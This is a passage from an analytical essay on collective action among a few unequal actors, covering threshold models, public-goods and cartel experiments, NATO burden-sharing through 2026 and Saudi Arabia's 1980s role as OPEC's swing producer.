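This is encouraging for small groups, whose members can often watch each other closely. But the result depends on outsiders getting nothing, as with an insurance scheme or a communications network. A collective good also benefits those who don't pay, so foresight can delay contributions. Suppose the five actors take turns paying towards the good that costs 52. Each has one turn, knows everyone's gain, sees all earlier payments, and will pay if it at least breaks even. Nobody gets a refund.

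| Order of turns | A pays | B pays | C pays | D pays | E pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 22 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| E, D, C, B, A | 45 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A goes first, it pays nothing, because it knows the others will cover the cost rather than lose the good. B knows that C, D and E will pay at most 30, so it pays 22. When A goes last, C, D and E can leave the whole cost to A and B, the two largest actors, and B pays just enough that A will pay the rest. A, the keenest actor, would therefore like to go first so that it can refuse to pay, unlike the keenest person in a riot, who goes first and brings in the others.

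Refusing to pay is risky for A unless it knows the others' gains very accurately. By A's estimate, the others together gain only 3 more than the good costs, so if that estimate is 4 too high, they won't pay and no one gets the good.

### Why a rate says little about five actors

Even when actors decide independently, a small group can differ greatly from the population it resembles. If a share p of a population would join, the share joining in random groups of n has a standard deviation of

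√[p(1 − p)/n]

If each actor joins independently with probability one half, the standard deviation of the share that joins is about 0.22 for groups of five and 0.005 for groups of 10,000. In about 95 percent of the large groups, between 49 and 51 percent of members will join. In groups of five, the chance that at most one or at least four members will join is 37.5 percent.

Results vary even more for the five unequal actors because so much depends on A. If each has an even chance of joining, the share of the group's total gain that belongs to those who join has a standard deviation of 0.27, about the same as for three equal actors. The five firms are also known rather than randomly sampled, so a researcher can study A directly to predict what it will do.

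The figure of 0.005 applies only if people decide independently. When they react to each other, large groups can also be hard to predict. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds are evenly spread between 0 and 99 percent. About 37 percent of these crowds contain nobody who will start a riot, and another 14 percent contain one such person but nobody willing to be second. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although the city's overall distribution of thresholds would lead everyone to riot.

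Fontanari's *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) gives a formula for groups of any size in which one person has already started. The table applies it to groups where each other person's threshold is equally likely to be at any level, including one so high that the person never joins.

| Outcome | Group of 5 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows | 41% | 37% |
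| Everyone joins | 20% | 1% |
| Average share taking part | 50% | 12% |

Small groups are much more likely to reach full participation because fewer steps can go wrong. But a starting share that is large enough in a crowd may be too small among five actors. In a follow-up with the same title, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026) studied groups with committed starters. For one bell-shaped distribution of thresholds, the critical starting share in a very large population is one ninth. Participation stalls at a quarter or less below that share, and everyone joins above it. One committed actor in five is well above that share, but their formula gives only a 16 percent chance that all five will take part and a 64 percent chance that nobody will follow.

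Macy and Evtushenko found another difference between small and large groups by letting people occasionally act against their thresholds. They used the distribution at which Granovetter's crowd jumps from a few rioters to nearly everyone. With fixed thresholds, the share of people who joined varied more between groups of 1,000 (a standard deviation of 41 percentage points) than between groups of 10 (28 points). With a little randomness, everyone in the groups of 1,000 soon joined, because someone nearly always acted early and filled a gap in the thresholds. The groups of 10 remained unpredictable, with a standard deviation of 21 points after 100 rounds. Macy and Evtushenko concluded that organisers of small groups need to make sure the instigators turn up, while organisers of large groups can concentrate on general enthusiasm. The advantage of large groups depends on people deviating from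 their thresholds independently, which may be less common when they all follow the same news.

### Forecasts that the actors read

People can also respond to what they expect others to do, so a published forecast may change the result. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Herbert Simon studied this problem in elections in 1954. Some voters like to back the winner and others the underdog, so a poll can win or lose votes for a candidate. Simon found that an accurate forecast was still possible, because the forecaster could take these reactions into account. But several forecasts might come true if the public believed them, which could allow the forecaster to choose the winner.

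Granovetter's second crowd, which stops at a single rioter, illustrates this. A forecast of one rioter is correct, but a forecast of 100 would also be correct if everyone believed it, since nobody needs more than 99 companions. No individual has much reason to prove the forecaster wrong, because in a crowd of 10,000, for example, one person's change of mind moves the result by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

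With only five actors, each one that reads the forecast is reading partly about itself. If analysts predict that A will pay for most of the good, B may read this and offer less, which gives A a reason to delay or to refuse publicly. Simon's forecaster could adjust the predicted vote share until it matched the voters' response to it. A yes-or-no forecast about A can't be adjusted this way, so if A is determined to do the opposite of whatever the forecaster publishes, every such forecast will be wrong.

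A and B may also want to fulfil a forecast. If analysts predict that A will pay 34 and B will pay 18 towards the good that costs 52, each gains by paying its predicted share as long as it expects the other to do the same. The forecast could give them figures to agree on, although they could also agree on a split by talking to each other.

Forecasting only how many actors will pay, and not which ones, can be worse than making no forecast. When the good costs 20, A and B would each buy it if the other did not. If both believe a forecast that A will pay, B keeps its money and A pays, and the roles reverse if the forecast is that B will pay. But if the forecast is only that one of the five will pay, A and B may each assume the other will, and then nobody pays.

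### What survives the change of scale

Small groups can have several stable outcomes. Kaminski gives an example with ten players, based on the economist Timur Kuran's model of revolutions. One player is a dissident who always protests, and one is a dictator who never will. Two others have a threshold of 2, and the remaining six have thresholds from 3 to 8. There are two stable outcomes: either the dissident protests alone, or everyone except the dictator joins him. If one player's threshold falls from 2 to 1, only the revolution remains possible. As in the crowd of 100, a tiny change in one person has a very large effect, but in a group of ten an organiser or a secret policeman may be able to find out who that person is.

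Expectations also matter at any scale. A and B face an assurance problem at a cost of 52, since each will pay its agreed part if it trusts the other to do the same. Oliver notes that some scholars see collective action in general as an assurance problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Where they are right, promises, visible first steps and shared beliefs can change the outcome in small groups as well as large ones.

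Granovetter thought his models might be useful for small groups, although he saw the most promise in situations with many actors and few established rules. Firms and states also contain large groups of people. Two of his original examples were strikes and elections. Teachers without tenure may wait for more colleagues to strike before joining than tenured teachers do, and some voters don't want to waste their vote. A threshold model may therefore describe actor A's staff or voters well, even if it describes A's dealings with B poorly. If enough staff or voters change their minds, A's leaders may have to change course, which would shift 45 percent of the group's interest at once. But the leaders may also resist, or use the pressure at home to argue for better terms from the other four.

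## Laboratory experiments with strong members, unequal groups and few rivals

Most of the experiments below used groups of two to twelve people, much closer in size to a handful of firms or states than to Granovetter's crowd of 100.

### One strong member in a group of three

Reuben and Riedl (2007), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, tested Olson's privileged group directly. They put 81 people in Amsterdam into groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds. Each round, every member received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common fund and keep the rest. In normal groups, each token in the fund paid 0.5 tokens to every member, so for each token contributed, the contributor lost half a token and the group gained half a token overall.

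In privileged groups, one randomly chosen member received 1.5 for each token in the fund, and the other two still received 0.5 each. This strong member got 60 percent of the group's benefit from each token, and the token cost only 40 percent of that benefit, so Olson's condition for paying alone held. The strong member earned the most by putting in all 20 tokens, whatever the others did.

In some groups, members could also punish each other after seeing everyone's contributions. Spending one token on punishment took three from the person punished. The table shows average contributions per round.

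| | Normal | Privileged | Normal, with punishment | Privileged, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group total, out of 60 | 12.63 | 26.04 | 47.19 | 37.08 |
| Strong member | – | 17.03 | – | 18.43 |
| Each other member | 4.21 | 4.50 | 15.73 | 9.32 |

Without punishment, the strong member provided most of the good, and the others still gave about as much as people in normal groups did. But each token in this game produces the same amount however many are already in the fund. On a decelerating curve, where later contributions add little after a large early one, the others might well have given less.

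The strong members did not give everything, although holding back cost them money. They gave less after rounds in which the others had given little, which Reuben and Riedl interpreted as punishment. The punishment was weak, because a strong member who withheld a token lost 0.5, as much as each of the others lost. When one of the others withheld a token, that person gained 0.5 and the strong member lost 1.5. *Social dilemmas among unequals* notes that reciprocity presumes group members have enough leverage to influence one another, and here the strong member had the least leverage despite having the most at stake. The others' contributions still fell over the ten rounds.

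Olson doubted that a large member could credibly threaten to cut back. The large members in this experiment did cut back, at least mildly, until the last round, when doing so could no longer influence the others.

### Why punishment worked less well in privileged groups

Punishment nearly quadrupled contributions in normal groups but raised them by less than half in privileged ones. The privileged groups ended up with a lower average, though with only six groups of each type that difference could be due to chance. Ordinary members contributed 15.73 tokens in normal groups and 9.32 in privileged ones, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

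Reuben and Riedl found two reasons for it. Strong members punished the others without much regard to how little each had given. And people who had given nothing raised their next contribution after being punished only about half as much as such people did in normal groups. The ordinary members also punished the strong one, especially early on, apparently just for being strong.

The payoffs may explain some of this resistance more simply. If only the strong member contributes its 20 tokens, all three members earn 30. If all three contribute 20 each, the strong member earns 90 and the others still earn 30. The two ordinary members therefore gain nothing from contributing, even together, whereas full contributions in a normal group raise everyone's earnings from 20 to 30. It isn't surprising that ordinary members resisted punishment meant to make them contribute for the strong member's benefit.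 Punishment might work better in a privileged group whose smaller members would also gain from a joint effort.

Punishment also raised the strong member's average earnings from 42.01 to 52.38 tokens a round, while the others' fell from 28.51 to 24.18. There was little sign of Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small in these groups once the strong member could punish the others.

### Rich and poor players with one target

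Reuben and Riedl's strong member gained more from the good but had no more to spend. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, gave people different amounts of money instead. They put 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of six. Each student started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 a round, and each group had ten rounds to collect €120. If the group reached the target, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50 percent chance that everyone would lose it.

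A computer set the contributions in the first three rounds. In equal groups, it took €2 a round from everyone. In unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so when players began making their own decisions, three had €28 and three had €40. In half of the groups, players could twice make nonbinding announcements of how much they planned to pay. The table shows how many groups reached the target.

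| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The evidence that inequality hurts is weaker than the title might suggest. If inequality had no effect, a drop at least as large as the one from five groups to two would still occur about one time in six. The evidence that announcements help is somewhat stronger. If they had no effect, a rise at least as large as the one from two groups to six would occur about one time in twelve.

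The expected payoffs explain why unequal groups found it harder to succeed. If everyone paid €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, a rich player would finish with €26, compared with an average of €20 if nobody paid. A poor player would finish with €14 if everyone paid and an average of €14 if nobody did. The poor therefore had no reason to pay an equal share, so the rich had to pay more.

In successful groups, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in failing groups. By the end, rich and poor players in successful groups had each given about €20, while in failing groups the rich had given €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Tavoni and colleagues concluded that early leadership by the rich was decisive. That is plausible, but nobody assigned some rich players to pay early and others to wait, so part of the link may exist because rich players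 gave up on groups that looked hopeless.

The target also left almost no slack. In an equal group, a player could pay at most €16 more and still end up with more than the average payoff from paying nothing. Five players could therefore raise only €80 of the €84 still needed. By a similar calculation, no five members of an unequal group could reach the target and all come out ahead. Every player, rich or poor, was indispensable at the outset, so the experiment can't show what happens when only the largest player is indispensable.

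Reuben and Riedl list other experiments in which giving players unequal starting money lowered contributions, raised them or made no difference. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that poor players contributed disproportionately in a similar ten-round game, the opposite of what Olson's idea of "exploitation" would suggest.

### A target nobody knows

Players in Tavoni's experiment knew exactly how much they had to collect. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied how cooperation changes when players don't know the exact amount. Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that players would cooperate when uncertainty about the target was below a certain level and fail to cooperate when it was above that level. Behaviour in the laboratory changed sharply around that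 level.

The five actors A to E, who gain 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5, show why. Suppose they have agreed to pay a total of 52. If the good is known to cost 52, anyone who holds back even 1 loses the good. Now suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from 32 to 72. Holding back 1 lowers the chance of getting the good by only 2.5 percentage points. B's expected loss is 0.625, less than the 1 it saves, so B does better to keep the money. A's expected loss is 1.125, so A keeps paying.

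In general, an actor has a reason to pay the last unit only if its gain is larger than the width of the range. If the range narrows to 42–62, B has a reason to pay again but C still doesn't. As the range widens, actors with unequal gains therefore lose their reason to pay at different points, and the one with the largest gain loses it last. But with a range of 32–72, even A would lose money by paying for everything itself, whatever amount it chose.

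*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) uses the same contrast in a game similar to Tavoni's, with 240 participants in groups of six. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while others were uncertain about it. A group that missed its target lost 90 percent of its remaining money. Each player twice proposed a group total and pledged their own contribution.

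In experiments of this kind, groups with a known target tend to propose, pledge and pay similar amounts. When the target is uncertain, people pledge less than they propose and pay less than they pledge. Tavoni's players knew the target and paid almost exactly what they pledged. Unequal groups pledged an average total of €32.60 per group for the last three rounds and paid €31.80. Pledges probably predict payments much less accurately when the target is uncertain.

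### Two, three and four rival firms

Market experiments involve an exclusive good, the higher price that firms get by holding back output. The table uses the market from the earlier five-firm cartel example, in which each firm earns 100 when all act independently. The last column shows what one firm earns if it expands output while the others keep to the agreement.

| Firms | All act independently | All restrain output | One cheats |
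|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 450 | 506 |
| 3 | 225 | 300 | 400 |
| 4 | 144 | 225 | 352 |
| 5 | 100 | 180 | 324 |

With two firms, restraint raises each firm's profit by 12.5 percent, and a firm that cheats raises its own profit by another 12.5 percent. With five firms, each of these increases is 80 percent, so the firms that would gain most from an agreement are also the most tempted to break it.

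*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier experiments of this type and reports new ones with two, three, four and five firms. Pairs showed some restraint in output. Groups of three produced about as much as independent firms would. Groups of four or five never restrained output and typically produced at least as much as independent firms would.

*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that later experiments have mostly agreed. When players couldn't communicate, Roux and Thöni found more restraint with two firms than with four, and Fonseca and colleagues found that restraint increased as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two.

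Oechssler, Roomets and Roth gave groups more time to learn to restrain output by letting players continue for 1,200 periods. Pairs slowly did so, as in an earlier study, but none of the four-firm markets restrained output permanently, and their average output stayed above the independent level throughout.

The number of actors clearly matters here, even in groups small enough for everybody to watch everybody else. The effect differs from tipping in a crowd, where each participant makes it easier for the next to join, because each additional firm in a market is another rival that may undercut the rest. These experiments therefore support Olson's worry about exclusive goods more than they support threshold models.

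### When rivals can talk

Communication removes much of the effect of group size. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, compared markets of two, four and six firms with and without non-binding written messages. Without messages, two firms restrained output more easily than larger groups, but when players could write to each other, the number of firms made no significant difference.

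Fonseca and Normann (2012) ran a similar comparison in markets of two, four, six or eight firms that set prices instead of output. Talking raised profits in markets of every size, but most in the medium-sized ones. Two firms can often collude without talking. The firms also kept colluding successfully after communication stopped.

The kind of communication matters too. In *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, non-binding price announcements helped two firms settle on a high price when they were alike, but did not help two unequal firms or groups of three or more. This suggests that large, unequal rivals may struggle to coordinate through press releases, and competition law usually forbids the private conversation that works better.

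Yet announcements alone seem to have helped Tavoni's groups of six, probably because the players' incentives differed from those of firms. A player who expected the group to reach €120 only if she contributed had a good reason to pay, so an announcement could reassure the others. A firm that hears its rivals announce a high price can profit by undercutting them, and the rivals know this.

In the group experiment reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about mood and prospects helped cooperative players keep investing when the group had fallen behind, but had no effect on genuine free riders.

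### Groups that can bind themselves

Schelling's smallest self-sustaining coalition lets the remaining actors free-ride. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied whether people would accept that. Their players could set up an institution to punish members who failed to contribute. In theory, rational players may form one even if it covers only part of the group, because its members still gain. In the experiment, players did form institutions, which increased cooperation and the group's earnings, though some attempts failed.

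Kosfeld and colleagues found that players resisted partial coalitions, which left others free to benefit without contributing, even where members would in theory come out ahead.

Such resistance can work like the threat Schelling considered, in which coalition members say they will disband unless the outsiders join. Members who care only about their own payoffs wouldn't carry out that threat, but people who dislike being taken advantage of might. This makes the threat more believable and also makes a complete breakdown more likely.

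Requiring everyone to agree gets harder as a group grows. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) compared groups of four, eight and twelve, and institutions almost never formed in the two larger sizes. Simple probability may explain much of this. If each person independently has a 70 percent chance of agreeing, everyone agrees in 24 percent of groups of four, 6 percent of groups of eight and 1 percent of groups of twelve. On the same assumption, five firms would all agree 17 percent of the time.

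### Whether a number or a share decides participation

Kalai's formation index, which is one less than the critical mass defined by Kalai and Kalai, predicts that joining becomes less attractive as it requires more committed participants. Kim, Min and Wooders (2024), in *Viable Nash Equilibria*, tested this in online sessions with 150 people recruited through the University of Mannheim. In groups of 10 or 20, each person chose whether to participate. Those who participated received €8 if their number exceeded an announced threshold and nothing otherwise. Those who stayed out had a 50 percent chance of €8, or 75 percent in one version. Each person made four choices with different thresholds, without learning the results in between. The table shows the percentage who participated.

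| Share of the group that participants had to exceed | 10 people, 50% chance outside | 20 people, 50% chance outside | 20 people, 75% chance outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97 | 95 | 98 |
| 40% | 93 | 90 | 82 |
| 60% | 70 | 72 | 50 |
| 80% | 37 | 43 | 29 |

The index did well within a group of fixed size, since participation fell as the threshold rose. But it omits group size. When more than eight people had to join, 90 percent participated in groups of 20 and only 37 percent in groups of 10. Participation depended on the share of the group required and on how good the alternative was, which the index also omits.

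These results support threshold reasoning fairly well if thresholds are expressed as shares rather than numbers. Their implications for five unequal actors are limited because the participants were identical, and because people who stayed out received nothing from the others' success, so nobody could free ride.

Even among identical actors with the same participation rate, the chance of success depends on group size. Suppose each person has a 70 percent chance of joining, independently of the others, and more than 60 percent must join for the group to succeed. A group of 20 succeeds 77 percent of the time, a group of 10 succeeds 65 percent of the time, and a group of five succeeds only 53 percent of the time.

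Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, ran contribution games with groups as large as 40 and 100, and their results contradicted the common assumption that larger groups are worse at providing a collective good. This finding can be reconciled with the failures of four-firm markets and eight-person institutions. An additional firm increases the temptation to cheat, and each additional person who must agree is another possible holdout. Adding a member to a contribution game has neither effect if each token still pays every member the same amount.

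### Students, small stakes and short games

Most of these participants were students playing for small sums. Reuben and Riedl paid an average of €13.76 for about an hour, and Kim and colleagues paid €10.12 for less than half an hour. A strong member in the Amsterdam experiment could express annoyance by withholding three tokens, at a cost of 1.5. A board of directors would have to explain a similar gesture to shareholders, and might not make it if it cost a billion dollars. But companies can also act on grudges, and they have more ways to do so than the participants had.

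*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes a study by Waichman and colleagues in which pairs restrained output more often than groups of three when they couldn't communicate, but the difference was not significant among managers. Managers may behave differently, or the sample may have been too small to detect the difference. This result is a reason not to assume that adding a third firm always reduces restraint.

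The statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. Members of a group influence each other, so each group counts as only one independent observation. Reuben and Riedl's 81 participants formed 27 groups, with only six to eight of each type.

Anonymity is perhaps the largest difference from the real cases. Tavoni's players saw what every other member contributed but never learned who they were, and they would not have to deal with each other again. The producers of a chemical or the members of an alliance know each other, have dealt with each other for years and expect to keep doing so. They can offer favours in other matters, hire each other's staff or go to court. They also built or inherited their positions, whereas a computer assigned the strong position to one student in Amsterdam, and her partners may have seen no reason for the choice.

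## Records of alliances and cartels: do the largest members carry the burden?

If small members "exploit" large ones, as Olson expected, an alliance's accounts should show it. Olson and Zeckhauser looked for this in NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They treated deterrence of a Soviet attack as a collective good. Once NATO was defending Germany and France, protecting Belgium cost almost nothing extra, and the other members could hardly leave Belgium out.

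In their model, each country weighs more defence against the other things its money could buy, and its allies' spending acts like extra income received as defence. Suppose each country alone would spend a tenth of its income on defence. Big Atlantis, with an income of 200, would spend 20, and Little Atlantis, with 100, would spend 10. If they become allies, Little Atlantis has its income of 100 plus 20 of free defence. It wants a tenth of that 120, or 12, as defence, but it already has 20, so it spends nothing.

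Allies of equal size share the burden equally but buy too little. On the same assumptions, two countries with incomes of 100 would each spend about 5.3. Their total of 10.5 is hardly more than either would buy alone, but a single country with their combined income would buy 20.

Olson and Zeckhauser allowed one exception to unequal burdens. In an all-out war, a country may put all its extra income into defence, so help from an ally doesn't reduce its own effort. Britain's war effort did not slacken between 1941 and 1944, although American forces grew fast.

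### The 1966 test

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by their national product in 1964 and by the percentage of it they spent on defence. The United States ranked first on both lists, spending 9 percent, and Luxembourg ranked last on both, spending 1.7 percent. The rank correlation was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. This was significant at the 5 percent level on a one-tailed test for a positive relationship. For 1960, the correlation was 0.635.

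The result depends heavily on a few countries. Without the United States and Luxembourg, the largest and smallest economies, the 1964 correlation among the remaining 12 members is only 0.19. Leaving out Portugal as well raises it to 0.55. Portugal was the second-smallest economy and the second-heaviest spender, at 7.7 percent, and it was fighting an independence movement in Angola at the time.

A second comparison involved NATO's shared supply depots and pipelines. Members had agreed in advance what percentage of the costs each would pay, so an ally that wanted another depot did not have to buy it alone. Olson and Zeckhauser expected this arrangement to remove large members' tendency to overpay. In 1960, the United States had 63 percent of the members' combined income and 74 percent of their military budgets, but paid 37 percent of the shared costs. Smaller economies tended to pay a larger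 percentage of their income towards these facilities, with a correlation of −0.54 between the size of the economy and the percentage paid.

This contrast is the most persuasive part of the paper, because a general American willingness to pay would not explain it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the agreement, because the depots and pipelines were in continental Europe and the countries where they stood eventually owned them, which gave those countries a private reason to pay.

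The paper also reports that, among 97 members of the United Nations, larger economies tended to come closer to paying their assessed contributions in full, or to exceed them by more (a correlation of 0.40). For foreign aid, the correlation between an economy's size and the share of income it gave was 0.77 in one set of data and 0.44 in another, though the second was not significant.

### Private benefits, and a correlation that faded

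Defence spending is an awkward measure of what a country does for its allies, because some of it, like Portugal's spending on its army in Angola, serves the country's own purposes. Soldiers recruited for those purposes may also strengthen the alliance. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies who distrust each other may end up with larger forces, because each has private reasons to arm.

The economist Todd Sandler and his colleagues added private benefits to the theory. According to Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, they distinguished weapons that deter an attack on any ally from weapons that mainly protect the country that owns them. A nuclear missile in Nebraska may deter an attack on Denmark, but an air-defence battery around Paris does little to protect Oslo. The more protective weapons an ally needs, the less of its defence it can leave to others, even if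 it is small.

In 1967, NATO replaced its threat of massive nuclear retaliation with a strategy of flexible response, which gave conventional forces a larger role. Sandler and Forbes found that the correlation between economic size and defence share fell from 0.32 in 1960 to 0.10 in 1975 and was no longer significant after 1967. Oneal and Diehl, who controlled for other influences, also found a much weaker effect of size after 1967, although it remained significant. The timing fits Sandler's explanation, but other events in those years, including the Vietnam War, also affected NATO's budgets.

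The result also depends on the choice of data. For 1960, Olson and Zeckhauser reported a correlation twice as large as Sandler and Forbes did. With so few countries, a different estimate of national product or a different list of members can change the correlation substantially.

Plümper and Neumayer also doubted that protective weapons are a purely private good. A country that can survive an attack risks less by promising to defend an ally, so protective weapons may make its promise more believable.

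### Free riding measured by changes in spending

Plümper and Neumayer thought all comparisons of spending levels were flawed. The United States, unlike Denmark, had military interests around the world, so it would probably have spent a larger share of its income than Denmark even without NATO. They therefore studied how 12 smaller allies changed their spending between 1956 and 1988.

For each ally, they estimated how much its spending grew when American spending grew, and how much it grew when Soviet spending was growing faster than American spending. They added the two responses and called an ally a free rider if the sum was less than 1. An ally would score 1 if it fully matched either superpower's growth or matched half of each. The table gives eight results.

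| Ally | Response to US growth | Response to Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

Every ally except Portugal scored below 1, although West Germany's result changed in one of the checks. The correlation between an ally's free riding and its size, measured by GDP, was close to zero with or without Portugal. After excluding Portugal, Plümper and Neumayer found less free riding among allies that bordered a Warsaw Pact country or lay within 150 miles of one by sea.

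These findings support half of Olson and Zeckhauser's theory. The smaller allies did leave much of the work to the United States, but the smallest did not leave more of it than the middle-sized ones. This may be because every other ally was small compared with the United States. Even Britain supplied no more than 7.4 percent of NATO's spending.

However, the scores don't measure who paid most. Britain scored far below Norway, yet in 1964 it spent 7 percent of its national product on defence and Norway spent 3.9 percent. The method counts an ally as a free rider if it starts with a heavy burden and lets others catch up, but not if it starts with almost nothing and keeps pace. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledged this problem.

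### NATO in 2026

At a summit in The Hague in 2025, NATO's members agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and security by 2035, up from the previous target of 2 percent. NATO (2026) divides this into at least 3.5 percent for core defence and up to 1.5 percent for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure, with a review in 2029. Spain negotiated an exemption, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), a briefing by the Washington think tank CSIS.

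The table compares NATO's July 2026 estimates of core defence spending with Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1964. The NATO estimates come from ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) and Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026). The 1964 figures are percentages of GNP, which differs slightly from GDP, and the German figure for that year is for West Germany.

| Country | 1964 | 2026 (estimate) |
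|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | – | 5.33% |
| Estonia | – | 5.11% |
| Latvia | – | 4.92% |
| Poland | – | 4.68% |
| Greece | 4.2% | 3.65% |
| United States | 9.0% | 3.17% |
| Germany | 5.5% | 2.69% |
| United Kingdom | 7.0% | 2.56% |
| France | 6.7% | 2.22% |

Three of NATO's smallest economies now spend the largest shares of their income on defence. But the United States' share of the alliance's defence spending was a little under 1.2 times its share of income in both 1964 and 2025. In 1964, it had 60 percent of the members' combined national product and did 71 percent of their defence spending. In 2025, its shares were 52 and 60 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. For 2026, ICDS puts American spending at $850 billion and that of the European members and Canada at $634 billion, both in 2021 prices.

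Olson and Zeckhauser's argument could explain the Baltic states' defence spending, because they noted that a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than a distant one does. Lithuania may have more to gain, relative to its income, than France. But if so, national income is a poor proxy for what each member gains, and their own test relied on that proxy.

Their paper repeats Olson's doubt that a large member can credibly threaten to cut back. In June 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a review of American forces in Europe and said his country's annual "NATO dues" would depend on whether other members met their targets. He was probably referring to NATO's common funds, of which the United States pays only about 15 percent, so carrying out the threat would withdraw only a very small part of its defence spending.

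CSIS estimates that European and Canadian spending rose by 54 percent in real terms between 2022 and 2025. Russia's invasion of Ukraine contributed to the increase, and American pressure may have too, but the spending totals don't show how much each contributed. Although all of the allies heard the American demands, those closest to Russia have gone furthest beyond them, which suggests that fear of Russia explains much of the difference between Lithuania and France.

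### Saudi Arabia and the price of oil

In OPEC, the oil exporters' group, a large member carried the burden for several years and then stopped. A high oil price is an exclusive good, so exporters that keep pumping take sales from those that cut back.

World demand for oil was falling in the early 1980s, and producers outside OPEC, especially in the North Sea and Mexico, were expanding. In March 1983, OPEC lowered its official price from $34 to $29 a barrel and limited its members' total output to 17.5 million barrels a day. Saudi Arabia agreed to act as the swing producer, adjusting its own output to meet the remaining demand at that price. Several other members exceeded their quotas or offered secret discounts, and Saudi Arabia cut further to offset their extra sales. The figures in the table are rounded annual averages.

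| Year | Saudi output, million barrels a day | World oil price, dollars a barrel |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 9.8 | 36 |
| 1982 | 6.5 | 33 |
| 1983 | 5.1 | 30 |
| 1984 | 4.7 | 29 |
| 1985 | 3.4 | 28 |
| 1986 | 4.9 | 14 |

At these prices, the value of Saudi output fell from about $350 million a day in 1981 to $95 million in 1985. In the summer of 1985, output dropped to roughly 2.5 million barrels a day. That autumn, Saudi Arabia stopped defending the price. It began selling oil under contracts that guaranteed refiners a margin whatever happened to the market, and raised output. By the middle of 1986, oil cost around $10 a barrel.

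Olson's rule that cutting output alone is profitable only for a firm with a large enough market share helps explain why Saudi Arabia stopped cutting. The country produced about a sixth of the world's crude oil in 1980 and about a sixteenth in 1985. Each cut left it with fewer barrels to sell at the higher price. Meanwhile, prices stayed high long enough for buyers to find ways to save oil and for producers outside the cartel to drill for more, so holding the price required ever larger cuts, until Saudi Arabia's market share was too small to make cutting alone worthwhile.

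The episode also counts against Olson's doubts about threats by large members. When the price halved in 1986, an exporter that could not increase its output lost half its revenue. Saudi Arabia lost only about a quarter because it had so much idle capacity to use. In December 1986, OPEC's members agreed on new quotas and a price of about $18. The price collapse may have been a deliberate punishment that brought the other members back into line, or Saudi Arabia may have run out of patience and money. The output figures are consistent with both explanations.

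### How long cartels last, and why they end

The wider evidence on cartels is ambiguous in the same way. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels tend to collapse because members secretly undercut the agreed price. Later theorists replied that price wars may hold a cartel together, since members who fear one have less reason to cheat. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of studies and found that in most comparisons of many cartels it was hard to tell whether a price war was a punishment for cheating or a breakdown of the cartel, and that detailed histories of single cartels were better at separating the two.

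Across the studies, cartels lasted about five years on average, but the average is misleading because many broke up in less than a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and some survived for decades.

In theory, a cartel with fewer members should be easier to sustain. Suppose equal firms share a monopoly profit, and a firm that cheats takes the whole profit once and then earns nothing. If δ is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period, each of n firms does better to remain loyal only if

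δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain a cartel, two equal firms must each value next period's dollar at 50 cents or more, and five equal firms at 80 cents or more. If shares are unequal, a firm with share s must value it at 1 − s dollars or more. In a cartel with the shares of actors A to E, from 45 down to 5 percent, A would stay loyal at 55 cents but E only at 95. The smallest member has the most to gain from cheating if it can serve the whole market, but small oil exporters, for example, lack the capacity to do so.

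The record supports the importance of concentration, though cartels do not seem to require it. Levenstein and Suslow found many successful cartels in industries with a lot of small firms, and nearly all of these relied on an industry association to organise them. Where the law restricts such associations, cartels are much more likely to succeed in industries with a few large firms. Having few members therefore seems to be a substitute for organisation.

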